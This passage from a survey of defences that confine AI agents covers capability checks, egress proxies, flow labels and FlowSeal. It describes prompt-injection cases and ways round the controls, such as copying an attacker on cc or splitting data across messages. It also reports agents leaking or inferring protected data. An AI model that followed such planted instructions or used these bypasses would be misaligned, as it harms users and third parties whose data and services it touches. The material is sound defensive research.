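With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents. The approver accepted every proposal in these runs, so the results measure how well the model wrote rules more than whether the guarantee holds. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of the rule changes were expansions.

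Shi and colleagues make the usual assumption that the user is well-meaning, so the generated rules would allow the false complaint to the caterer too. They also exclude attacks that use only actions the task needs, such as tricking an agent into favouring one seller's product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, and that people make mistakes when writing rules by hand.

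*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) instead has the party responsible for a data source set the limit on what any agent may do with it. Whoever builds an agent can narrow those permissions but not widen them. The design doesn't require the data's owner to operate the agent, so an outside organisation could in principle set the limit for its own data.

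### Who chose the payee

A rule that allows payments must also control who receives them. AgentCap does this by combining a capability with an integrity label. In its banking example, the policy engine issues a signed token that permits one payment within 30 seconds. The engine refuses to issue the token if the payee's details appeared only in untrusted text, but the payment can go ahead if the user also named the payee. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on either of the paper's two benchmarks.

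*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) generalises the combination. It derives capabilities only from the user's authenticated request, so nothing the agent reads or writes can create or widen one. Before each call, PACE checks the call's effects against these capabilities. A separate path check graphs how data from untrusted or protected sources reached the call. If a path leads to an unsafe effect, PACE looks for the least disruptive place to cut it, which usually means blocking the call.

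Li and colleagues tested PACE with three models on eight benchmarks. PACE had the lowest attack success rate of any defence in 62 of 79 combinations of attack type and model, and tied for lowest in another 14. They also ran a search that adapted its attacks to the defence. It succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with it, though with only 30 targets, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11 per cent.

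In the tested version, the capability check could let through a call that the path check had blocked, so the proof that no harmful path remains doesn't cover every call in the tests. The path check can recognise some encoded copies of protected data, but it misses paraphrases and data that an agent sends in pieces.

### Values the agent never saw

A permitted call can return more than the agent should see. Millstone and colleagues therefore filter responses as well as requests. Their software can remove records, delete fields or mask text before a response reaches the model.

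They tested it on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track projects and support requests, in 3,621 trials across four models and several configurations. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through. Agents with only written rules in their prompt failed 57.6 per cent of the time, and adding the enforcement software reduced this to 0.2 per cent.

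The written rules reduced the share of answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5 to 3.7 per cent, but the share of trials in which protected data reached the model fell only from 55.1 to 52.1 per cent.

In four of the 1,065 trials with full enforcement, the answer contained a protected email address that the agent had never seen but had worked out from a visible name and the usual format of the organisation's addresses. In another trial, an agent searched a hidden email field for fragments of text and reported two matching records for "@partner" and one each for "yara" and "singh". The filter worked as designed in all five cases, but the agent still disclosed protected information.

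Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate rules about time or running totals, such as a limit on how many records an agent may read in a day. Many ordinary limits, including spending limits, take this form.

### An agent with £200 to spend

Suppose Alex's employer deploys an agent to organise a team lunch. The agent may draft emails but not send them, read Alex's calendar but not invite anyone, and spend up to £200 in total with three named sellers. It has no other tools.

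| Grant | Harms to others that become impossible | Harms that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Draft emails | Sending threats, spam or a stranger's personal details | A false complaint that Alex sends without checking |
| Read the calendar | Moving or cancelling other people's meetings | Revealing in a draft why a colleague was away |
| Spend £200 with three sellers | Paying anyone else with stolen or misdirected money; spending more than £200 | Placing orders nobody wants; putting a colleague's medical details in an order note |

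The agent cannot cause the harms in the middle column, whatever it intends or Alex or an attacker tells it to do. This holds only if the tools work as described and the agent has no other way to act. For instance, if Alex's drafts folder is shared, saving a draft already reveals it to other people.

The operator could prevent some of the remaining harms with narrower grants, such as an order form with no free-text note, but only if someone thinks of those grants.

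The £200 limit needs more than a check on each payment. If the rule only requires each payment to be at most £200, the agent can pay £150 to each seller and spend £450. The policy engine has to remember the amount already committed, s, and allow a new payment a only if

s + a ≤ 200.

A payment quota also has to account for payments whose outcome is unclear. The system in *Agenra* (2026) counts an authorised attempt against its quota even if the tool then fails. This keeps the agent within the limit but may leave part of the budget unused.

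*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) enforces limits on totals by requiring the agent to supply a mathematical proof with each call. In its example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most €2,000 of a family's money, including fees, and may send a passport only to the consulate. For each booking, the agent must prove that the total will stay within the limit, and a small program checks the proof before the booking goes ahead. The agent can choose the amounts and their order, so nobody has to set a separate limit for each payment. The two parties to the contract still write its terms, and a third person can rely on it only if those terms include one that protects them.

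### Browsers and shells

The lunch agent is easy to confine because each of its tools does one thing. A browser tool may offer only "click" and "type", but "click" can open a menu or cancel a stranger's booking. A shell is just as broad. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't yet control agents that work through graphical interfaces.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examines OpenClaw and three similar agents, which run on a user's computer and can install extensions written by strangers. All four enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level as the software that processes incoming text. Operating systems keep such checks separate from less trusted software, so that an attacker who takes over that software can't switch them off. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating-system techniques could fix many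 of the weaknesses they found, but that some of the agents' abilities are insecure by design.

Developers can divide a broad tool into smaller grants. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) has the agent write its code in a restricted form of the Scala programming language. The compiler rejects code that would bypass the capability system, so accepted code can reach files, the network and other programs only through a controlled library. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes short-lived grants for each task, which the operating system helps to enforce. Neither method helps much with a website that offers only buttons, because what a click does depends on the site.

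### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

An agent can also cause harm through a series of calls that are each allowed. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, list this among the threats their design doesn't address. They suspect it is the most important of them, because planning agents are meant to break goals into permitted steps.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file's name doesn't reveal that it contains the invoices. A capability check would allow the request, and the auditor would receive the suppliers' details.

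Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files went into which others, much like taint tracking. When it could block actions, the share of test cases in which a harmful action went through fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. They also asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests, compared with 32.5 per cent for those who saw a full log of earlier steps and 24.2 per cent for those who saw a summary of the combined effect. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance, but both were clearly better than the ordinary prompt.

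AgentCap tries to prevent such sequences by forbidding an agent to hold certain capabilities together, such as one that reads sensitive data and one that sends messages outside. It checks only the capabilities held in the current session, so a plan spread over two sessions could get past the rule.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-30B, on a calendar task. In 22 of 60 runs, the model disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to, although every step was permitted. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose barely helped, and 20 of 60 runs still failed. A guard that tracked the total disclosure prevented every failure and blocked none of the harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never disclosed more than the user had agreed to.

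Pandey and colleagues also prove that a monitor that watches only one run can't catch some violations, even if it records the whole run. Suppose an agent may tell others when Alex is free but not why Alex is busy. The agent offers 10 o'clock if a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and 11 o'clock if that slot is a confidential job interview. Alex is free at both times, so each offer is allowed by itself, but someone who knows the pattern can learn about the interview from an offer of 11 o'clock.

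Write D(t) for what the agent may reveal in run t (here, when Alex is free) and O(t) for what it discloses. The rule is a form of noninterference that makes room for permitted disclosures. For any two runs t and t′ with the same request,

D(t) = D(t′) ⇒ O(t) = O(t′).

A single run can't break this rule, because a violation requires two runs that conflict. A monitor that checks one run at a time must therefore either miss every violation or sometimes raise a false alarm.

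Pandey and colleagues note that a designer can prevent the problem instead of detecting it, by producing each disclosure from permitted information alone. For the lunch agent, this means replacing access to the calendar with a tool that returns only free and busy times, so the reason can't affect the agent's answer. A monitor that checks single runs couldn't ensure this without false alarms.

### The cost in unfinished work

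Narrow grants also stop some legitimate work. In Millstone and colleagues' trials, the share of requests that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent when the software enforced the rules. Part of this drop was intended, because the policy was supposed to deny 12 of the benchmark's 71 tasks or hold them for approval. Agents fulfilled 71.7 per cent of requests on tasks that the software allowed with restrictions, and 90.0 per cent on the five tasks it did not restrict.

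Li and colleagues turned on PACE's checks separately for a subset of their test cases, using the open model Qwen-3.8-27B. AgentDyn is a benchmark of longer tasks whose plans change along the way. All figures are percentages.

| Checks in use | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 66.7 |
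| Path check only | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Capability check only | 0.0 | 64.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| Complete system | 0.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 33.3 |

The capability check stopped nearly as many attacks as the path check and let the agent complete far more tasks. The path check alone blocked so much that the agent completed no AgentDyn tasks. Even the complete system halved the task completion rate on this subset of AgentDyn, although it lowered the rate by less than three percentage points on the full benchmark. How much confinement reduces task completion evidently depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

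Shi and colleagues report that agents lost little usefulness with Progent, but in those runs the system granted every request for wider permissions. If an operator refused such requests, the agent would be more tightly confined but couldn't finish the to-do list in the email.

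## Egress policies: limiting where an agent can send

A browser or a shell is hard to divide into narrow capabilities, but an operator can still control where its traffic goes. An *egress policy* is a rule about which outside destinations an agent may contact, and how. Operators usually enforce the policy, as in Flowsh, with a *proxy*, a program that outgoing connections must pass through. The simplest policy is an *allowlist*, which names the approved destinations and blocks all others.

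### What a proxy can check

A proxy can check where a connection is going, which protocol it uses (such as web, email or file transfer), how much data the agent sends and how often. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can usually read the name of the host but not which page the agent requests or what it submits. To read these, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which works only if the agent's machine trusts a certificate that the proxy issues.

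After decrypting a request, the proxy can also check its *method*, a word that identifies the type of request. GET is for fetching a page, POST for submitting data such as a completed form, and DELETE for removing something from the server.

Even a proxy that reads everything can't verify some facts that matter to outsiders. If an agent complains to a caterer that the food never arrived, the proxy can't determine from the address, method or text whether the complaint is true.

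Rules based on host names are also weaker than they seem. The operator approves a name, but the connection goes to a numeric address, which whoever controls the name can change after the check. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes a check that reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

### Allowlists in current products

Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, introduces outbound policies for Foundry, Microsoft's platform for running agents. The example is an invoice agent that needs two services, one to look up vendors and one to check payment records. An unfamiliar upload link in a document, or a software library that follows an unexpected web address, could cause the agent to connect elsewhere. The operator therefore writes a policy that allows the two host names and denies everything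 else. In Audit mode, Foundry only observes the agent's calls, so the operator can see which destinations the agent uses. In Enforced mode, Foundry blocks calls to any host the policy doesn't allow.

The policy is part of the agent's definition, not its code. A check inside the code covers only the calls that pass through it, and a new library may bypass it. No policy blocks Foundry's own platform connections. Microsoft published the feature in September 2026 as a preview not intended for production use.

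Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox for shell commands. According to Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, a proxy on the user's machine checks each host a command tries to reach against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. The user's permission settings determine what happens if the host isn't on the list.

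The sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in web fetch and search tools run outside it, so the shell's allowlist doesn't limit which pages the agent can fetch. Several kinds of extension also run outside it, including local programs that supply extra tools. Users can exempt particular commands, and the agent can ask to run a command without the sandbox. Separate permission rules cover the web tools, but an operator who wants one egress policy for the whole agent would have to enforce it outside the agent, for instance at the company firewall. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and similar agents and concluded that operating them securely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration.

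In the cloud version of Codex, the agent has no internet access unless the user enables it. The user can then restrict it to listed domains and, unlike with a domain list alone, also to the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which only ask for information. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a bug report with a hidden instruction to run a command that posts part of the user's project history to an attacker's server. Either restriction would block that request. With only the domain restriction, however, the agent can still post to approved sites. OpenAI's preset list of sites for downloading software includes GitHub and GitLab, so an agent with a user's login could fill strangers' projects there with useless bug reports.

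These controls are mostly meant to prevent leaks. Microsoft says Foundry's managed network helps prevent data from escaping. OpenAI lists four dangers of internet access: prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, malware, and use of content with licence restrictions. Only the last involves an outsider's interests, and OpenAI presents all four as risks to the user's environment.

Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, reports a similar emphasis in Microsoft's five questions for companies that deploy agents. The questions cover what an agent can access, what it can influence, where data can go, and whether the company can reconstruct what the agent did and control the cost. One practitioner commented that a misbehaving agent usually shows up in the bill before the security logs. But the operator's bill would not include what the price-monitoring agent's queries cost the company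 that had to answer them.

### Guarding the recipient field

An egress rule can also apply to a tool call before it becomes network traffic. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, treat each call as a proposed new row in a database table and check the row before running the tool. For an email, the main check is simple. If r is the recipient in the call and r\* is the recipient named in the user's task, the email may go only if

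r = r\*.

If the task names nobody, the software sets r\* to a placeholder that matches no real address, which blocks all email. In some tasks the agent must find the destination itself, such as the account number on a bill. That number must appear in something the agent has read, and a language model checks that material for planted instructions.

A model writes these rules separately for each task and is told what to leave unguarded. It must not write rules about the body of an email, on the reasoning that private data can't reach an attacker if the destination is right. Searches and other reading need no rule, and the agent may visit any web address unless the task names one. The copy fields (cc and bcc) are also unguarded, because the software can't constrain lists of addresses. It seems a hijacked agent could therefore get around the rule by writing to the approved recipient and copying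 in the attacker.

When a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and can try again. With the open model Qwen3 235B, the agent completed 61 per cent of tasks on AgentDyn, the benchmark of longer tasks, and no attack succeeded. With these explanations, completion was 6.5 percentage points higher than with no defence, but it was 36.2 points lower when the software ended the task at the first violation. The attack results reflect the whole set of rules, including a model's check for planted instructions, and not the recipient rule alone.

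The instructions describe the recipient rule as a defence against data theft, but it would also protect strangers from an agent that emails people the user never mentioned. The rule cannot check a call that doesn't specify a recipient. For example, in the benchmark's shopping setting, the tool that cancels a calendar event takes only the event's identifier, although a cancellation affects everyone invited.

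### Dropping forged traffic at its source

Internet engineers were writing egress rules to protect strangers before agents existed. In a *denial-of-service attack*, an attacker overloads someone else's machine. Attackers commonly do this by sending the machine many requests to open a connection, each with a forged return address. The machine reserves resources for each request and waits for a reply that never comes. If the forged address belongs to a real computer, that computer receives the unwanted answers, and the victim of the attack may block that computer's network, which is innocent.

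Ferguson and Senie (2000), in *Network Ingress Filtering*, urged internet providers to drop such traffic where it starts. Their document is better known as BCP 38, for "Best Current Practice". Suppose a provider has assigned a customer the range of addresses P. The router on that customer's link forwards a packet with source address s only if

s ∈ P.

This is called ingress filtering because the packets are entering the provider's network, but it limits what the customer can send out. It mainly protects potential victims on other networks, who have no contract with the customer or the provider.

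The rule is easy to adopt because the provider already knows which addresses it assigned. The router reads only one field, so it doesn't need to inspect the packet's content or know the sender's motive. Legitimate traffic rarely fails the check. The main exception was an early system for mobile devices, which sent packets from one network with an address from another. Its designers developed a workaround. Ferguson and Senie rejected a stricter check, which would have tested whether replies to the packet's source address would leave by the link the packet arrived on, because internet traffic too often takes different routes in each direction.

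The filter also makes it easier for providers to trace an attack, because the attacker has to use an address from the right range. But it does nothing against a flood from genuine addresses, and a customer can still forge the address of a neighbour in the same range.

The price-monitoring agent used no forged addresses, so BCP 38 would have let its queries through. The company that received them still couldn't tell whose account was behind them. An operator's proxy could add a truthful name and contact address to every web request and prevent the agent from changing them. Like the check on source addresses, this requires only information the operator already has. The company would then know whom to contact, though this would not stop a flood of queries.

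### Capping what a compromised machine can do

A *honeypot* is a computer that researchers leave open to attack so they can watch what intruders do. An intruder who takes it over can use it to attack others, so the researchers have to protect outsiders from the honeypot. The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy*, a 2005 guide, calls this task *data control*.

All traffic passes through a gateway that the intruder can't reach. The gateway first counts outgoing connections and blocks any beyond a limit, by default 15 a day for TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic. A limit of n connections in a period T allows a burst of n and then one every T/n, so in the guide's example, a limit of 25 a day lets an intruder make 25 connections at once and then about one an hour. The limit stops attacks that need many connections, such as floods and mass scanning.

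A computer worm could still infect other machines with its first 15 connections. A second program therefore checks each packet for known attacks, and if it finds one, it drops the packet or alters it so that the attack fails. It lets harmless queries through, including simple GET requests, because the researchers learn nothing from an intruder who can't do anything. If the program crashes, the gateway forwards no traffic.

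Researchers could install the whole system from a CD instead of building each part, and they could set the limit according to how much risk they would accept. This made the system easier to adopt, but an attack would harm someone other than the person who chose the limit. The guide says that data control reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

### Containing live malware

Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011), in *GQ*, describe a system they had run for six years that applied finer rules to malicious software run deliberately for research. Researchers who study networks of hijacked computers need the software to contact its controllers, because otherwise it does nothing useful to study. But the same software may also send spam or attack websites, so GQ separated the two kinds of traffic.

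For each new flow of data, a *containment server* chooses among six actions:

- forward it unchanged;
- limit its rate;
- drop it;
- redirect it to a different destination;
- reflect it to a *sink server*, which accepts the traffic in place of the real target;
- rewrite its contents on the way.

A separate filter limits the rate of connections, both in total and to any single destination.

The researchers begin by blocking all outside contact and redirecting the traffic to a sink. They study what the software tries to send, work out which messages fetch its instructions, and allow only those, as narrowly as they can. For example, they might allow GET requests to web addresses of a particular form. They don't allow all web traffic, because the software might use the same protocol to fetch instructions and to attack websites. In one GQ activity report, the system forwarded 682 flows from a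 spam program called Grum to its controllers, while the sink received 144,997 attempts to send mail.

Published accounts of a network called Storm claimed that the machines relaying its messages did no harm themselves. But GQ's sink then received attempts from these machines to log in to other people's web servers and plant malicious code in their pages. A looser policy based on those accounts would have let the attacks through.

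GQ also shows that it is hard to tell from the sending side which messages are harmless. The researchers once allowed the spam program Waledac to send a single test message to a Gmail server. The program sent a distinctive greeting, Google recognised it, and GQ's addresses ended up on a blocklist. The researchers then stopped allowing even such test messages.

Kreibich and colleagues complain that other researchers often neglected containment because they saw it as a chore. GQ made containment easier by separating the policies, which change with each experiment, from the machinery that enforces them. A new policy could build on an existing one that denies everything. Writing tight rules also helped the researchers themselves, because it taught them how the software worked and kept their addresses off blocklists. They admit that the process was still manual and could take a long time.

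### What an outward rule for agents needs

All three precedents protect people outside the arrangement, and none relies on a list of trusted destinations. An outward rule for agents could borrow three things from them.

Read-only access would be the default. The agent could look at any permitted site, but would need a specific grant to submit, change or delete anything there. Codex's option to allow only information requests is close to this, although OpenAI offers it to protect the user. A stricter approach is to search a stored index of the web instead of fetching live pages, which OpenAI says Codex does by default. This is meant to reduce exposure to prompt injection, but these searches also put no load on other people's servers.

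The second is a cap for each recipient. Let n(r) be the number of requests the agent has sent to recipient r in the current period, c(r) the limit for that recipient and C the limit for all recipients together. A new request to r may go only if

n(r) < c(r) and Σ n < C,

where the sum runs over all recipients. The total limit restricts spam to many people, and the individual limit prevents a flood to one. The Honeynet Project needed only a total because 15 connections a day can't overwhelm anyone. A working agent may need thousands, which could be too many for a small company's server. The proxy also has to count requests and not connections, since one encrypted connection can carry many requests.

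An operator has to decide what counts as one recipient. A large company may use hundreds of host names, while GitHub's users all share one. An operator also can't know how much traffic a stranger's server can take. Earlier network designs dealt with this by letting the receiver decide. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, in which senders needed the receiver's permission and network equipment discarded traffic that didn't carry it. The paper adapts the idea to agents, but has the operator's own policy system issue the permission. This suits the paper's aim of keeping the user's data private, but it no longer lets the receiver decide.

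The third is redirection to a test copy. While an operator is developing an agent, its emails and orders can go to a sink that answers like the real service. The sink may have to imitate the service closely. Some of GQ's spam programs stopped working when the sink's greeting differed from the real mail server's, so the researchers had the sink contact the real server and copy its greeting. An agent that recognises a test copy might also behave differently there. Unlike the spam, which nobody needed to arrive, an agent's booking eventually has to reach the restaurant.

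### A booking form at an approved site

Suppose Alex asks an agent to make a reservation for four at a restaurant whose site is on the allowlist. The table adds one rule at a time.

| Rule for the restaurant's site | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| The site is on the allowlist | Book every table for the month under invented names |
| Read-only access | Look at menus and free times, but not book |
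| Also one submission a day, to the booking page only | Book one table that nobody will use |
| Also a rehearsal on a test copy, which Alex checks | Make any booking that Alex approves, honest or not |

The allowlist alone doesn't protect the restaurant, because every harmful booking goes to an approved destination. The cap limits the harm from this agent to at most one empty table a day, rather than a month of lost business. It can't limit the combined harm from a thousand agents with different operators, each within its own cap, because only the restaurant receives all of their bookings.

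The form may also have a box for special requests, where the agent could disclose a colleague's medical details, as in the lunch agent's order note. Tran and colleagues warn that a rule about destinations can't prevent an agent from telling an approved recipient too much. A proxy that decrypts the request could remove the text in the box, but it would also remove a genuine allergy warning.

Read-only access can also have side effects. A GET request is supposed to leave the server's data unchanged, but the site's software decides what the request does. Many services email links that cancel a booking or confirm a subscription as soon as someone opens them, and a proxy that checks only the method would let an agent follow them. Tools can have the same problem. In the AgentDyn shopping tasks that Summers and colleagues used, the tool that fetches unread emails also marks them as read, so the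 owner of a shared inbox could miss a message that only the agent has opened. An operator therefore needs to know what each request does before treating it as read-only, and often can't find this out for a stranger's website.

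## Protecting other people's information

A confidentiality label stays with the information it marks, unlike an egress policy. Flow control is therefore better suited to keeping outsiders' data from the wrong readers than to protecting outsiders in other ways.

Agents leak such data even when nobody attacks them. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) gave an OpenClaw agent 39 series of everyday tasks and found 87 privacy failures in 240 steps. In 67 of the failures, the agent did what the user asked, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. In one case, the agent told a food bank coordinator about a volunteer's recovery from addiction.

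The researchers also built a benchmark of 986 such series, in which each sensitive fact has a list of the people who may know it. Without extra protection, six models kept every fact among the people on its list in only 13.0 to 52.9 per cent of the series. Telling the models to protect privacy changed the share of safe steps by at most 3.2 percentage points.

### Labels with owners

The reader sets in Microsoft's inbox example specify who may see an email, but not who may change the set. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) adds that information. Each label contains one or more policies, and each policy names an owner, who is the source of the information, and the readers the owner allows.

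Suppose Mark has emailed Jane about his health, and his doctor, Nadia, has sent her a separate note. If Jane's agent writes a summary of both, its label is

{Mark: Mark, Jane; Nadia: Nadia, Jane}.

Only people whom every owner allows may read the summary:

{Mark, Jane} ∩ {Nadia, Jane} = {Jane}.

Anyone may make a label stricter by removing readers or adding owners, but only a program with an owner's authority may relax that owner's policy. If Nadia adds Mark to her readers, he can read the summary too. She can't give access to Mark's ex-wife, Emily, because Mark's policy still excludes Emily. No central administrator has to approve either decision.

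Myers and Liskov illustrate the model with a medical study. Each patient's record starts with the label {patient: patient, hospital}. A trusted program with the patient's authority removes identifying details and changes the label to {researchers: patient, researchers}. The researchers can then let someone else's statistics package read the data. The package can't pass the data on because it is a reader, not an owner. Finally, the researchers publish their results.

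The patient can't veto publication, because the trusted program replaced the patient's policy with the researchers'. Myers and Liskov consider this acceptable if the study has so many patients that nobody can identify one from the results. An owner's protection therefore depends on every program with the owner's authority.

Data can also describe someone other than its source. If Jane writes a note about Mark, she is its source and would normally own it. To protect Mark, someone has to name him as an owner of the note.

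### Why a permitted reader is not enough

Owner labels still reduce privacy to a list of allowed readers. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) proposed judging privacy more broadly, by whether information is collected and passed on according to the norms of its setting. According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, contextual integrity may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars of law and computer science.

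A later article, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), describes a flow of information by five parameters. If Nadia tells Jane about Mark's illness in confidence, they are:

- the sender, Nadia;
- the recipient, Jane;
- the subject, Mark;
- the type of information, a diagnosis;
- the *transmission principle*, or the condition on which the information passes, here confidentiality.

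If Nadia sold Jane the diagnosis instead, only the transmission principle would change. A label that lists Jane as a reader permits both disclosures, although most people would object to the sale.

Consent is one of many transmission principles. Others include a legal requirement or a judge's warrant, and sometimes a parent must consent instead of the subject. Nissenbaum cites a US health-privacy rule that lets patients see their psychotherapy notes only if their psychiatrist approves. Owner labels can represent an owner's permission, but they have no field for these other conditions.

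Someone applying contextual integrity starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, then weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. In healthcare, for example, controlling an infectious disease may justify telling public health officials about a patient even if the patient objects. Nissenbaum acknowledges the objection that established norms may favour the powerful, and hopes that weighing these factors will expose such cases.

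A policy engine could store the five parameters as fields, but it often couldn't verify them. For example, it could check that Mark clicked "agree", but not that Jane will keep a confidence. Anupam Datta, who has worked on formal versions of the theory, wants to add a sixth parameter for how the recipient will use the information. A label could record the intended use, but the system couldn't enforce it after the information leaves.

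### Mark, Jane and Emily

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that gives the person described in the data a say over its release. In the paper's main example, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental-health diagnosis, and Emily wants to know it.

The strongest earlier defences instruct the agent to check who is asking, request Mark's permission and wait for his reply. This works only if the model recognises a request for private information. Shim and colleagues defeated these defences with requests that looked like routine shared work, without planting any hidden instructions.

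FlowSeal moves the decision to release data out of the agent's conversation:

1. Before the agent starts, FlowSeal registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it. Mark can register records himself, or software can infer this *provenance label* from an email's sender or a document's access list.
2. FlowSeal assumes that the agent may know any registered record, and scans what the agent reads for more of them. Anything derived from two records needs permission for both.
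3. When the agent tries to send or share something, an *interceptor*, ordinary code outside the model, stops the call and checks the destination. It allows recipients Mark has approved and blocks those he has banned.
4. For any other recipient, a separate model compares the proposed message with the protected records and answers "safe" or "blocked". This checker doesn't see the conversation with Emily.
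5. After a block, the agent can rewrite the message or request access. The request goes to Mark, not Jane. If he agrees, Emily may receive the records he approved.

The underlying lattice has three levels, ⊥ ⊑ agent ⊑ ⊤. Mark's records are at ⊤ and unapproved outsiders are at ⊥. The agent's working memory rises to the middle level once it has read a protected record. If ℓ gives the level of content c or destination d, the agent may send c to d only if

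ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE.

Anything the agent writes after reading a record ranks above ⊥, so the agent can send it to an unapproved outsider only if the declassification step allows it. Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach such an outsider unless the checker wrongly approves it.

FlowSeal was tested with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, on 105 scenarios, each run three times. Against one kind of disguised request, the share of sensitive items that leaked fell from 52.2 per cent with the consent instructions to 0.5 per cent with FlowSeal. For two other kinds, it fell from 75.6 to 2.3 per cent and from 43.8 to 2.2 per cent. Across all eight attacks, between 0 and 3.3 per cent of sensitive items leaked with FlowSeal.

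FlowSeal completed 72.4 per cent of ordinary tasks that needed no private information, such as giving Emily general advice on supporting Mark. The best of the earlier defences completed 75.9 per cent but leaked 13.3 to 54.7 per cent of items under the three disguised attacks. Each run with FlowSeal took about 37 per cent longer and cost 1.7 US cents more than a run with an undefended agent.

In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts filled with fictional data, 34.7 per cent of items leaked under an earlier defence and none leaked under FlowSeal. The earlier defence used a model to judge each disclosure but couldn't block disclosures itself.

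### How much depends on the checker

Shim and colleagues also removed or altered FlowSeal's components one at a time. The table gives the percentage of sensitive items leaked and the percentage of ordinary tasks completed. Leaks were measured under the attack for which FlowSeal reduced leakage to 0.5 per cent.

| Version | Items leaked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5 | 72.4 |
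| No instructions to the agent about FlowSeal | 8.8 | 74.4 |
| No interceptor | 28.4 | 81.2 |
| Checker approves everything | 24.9 | 79.4 |
| Checker blocks everything | 1.3 | 0.0 |

FlowSeal leaks almost as much as it does with no interceptor if the checker approves everything, and the agent completes no tasks if the checker blocks everything. The labels and the interceptor ensure that the check happens, but a model has to tell harmless messages from leaks. FlowSeal is therefore less deterministic than its proof might suggest, although its checker is harder to manipulate than the agent.

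The checker sometimes misses a paraphrase and can block a harmless message that merely mentions a protected record. Shim and colleagues warn that an attacker might also split a fact across several messages that each look innocent. In one failure, FlowSeal released a health detail that nobody had registered.

FlowSeal also withholds information that the owner is willing to share. In a separate test, the requests were legitimate and the owners had instructions to consent when asked. FlowSeal disclosed 32.7 per cent of the requested items, while the earlier defences disclosed 61.0 to 85.6 per cent. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often. It asked an average of 0.71 times per run, compared with 0.92 to 1.01 times for the others. This is probably only part of the explanation, since disclosure fell by a larger proportion than consent requests did.

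The tests treat the recipient as the adversary and Jane's agent as trustworthy. They don't cover a case where Jane herself wants to expose Mark. FlowSeal's interceptor would check the message in that case too, but only if Jane couldn't switch it off or edit the list of approved recipients.

### Data about several people

FlowSeal depends on identifying the people each record concerns. Software can easily read email headers and access lists, but these identify only senders and readers, and the text may describe other people. Similarly, a file system may list one owner for a photo that shows ten people.

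A model could try to identify the other people whose information needs protection. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, June 2026) tested this ability in eight open models, six from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Llama 3.1. The test used 97 short scenarios involving material such as group chats, meeting notes and contact lists. The models date from 2024, so current ones probably do better.

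Six of the eight models recognised more than 90 per cent of the time that the data belonged to several people. The models were worse at naming the secondary subjects, the people other than the main subject whose information the data would reveal. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored about 80 per cent on this, and the other seven scored below 74 per cent. The two largest Qwen models correctly judged whether sharing was appropriate 91 to 96 per cent of the time.

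The high scores are less impressive than they look because every scenario involved co-owned data and inappropriate sharing. A model that always answered "yes" to the question about co-ownership and "no" to the one about sharing would have scored 100 per cent on both. The question about secondary subjects was harder to get right with a fixed answer, and it is the most relevant one for labels because an owner label protects only the people it names. The benchmark tests how models answer questions, not whether an agent with tools would protect secondary subjects.

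### When the user releases the data

Even if the label names the right people, an exception in the policy may let the user ignore it. Microsoft's sample rule for chat channels, for example, waives the reader check in trusted contexts. With R for the people who may read the content and M for the members of the channel, it allows a message if

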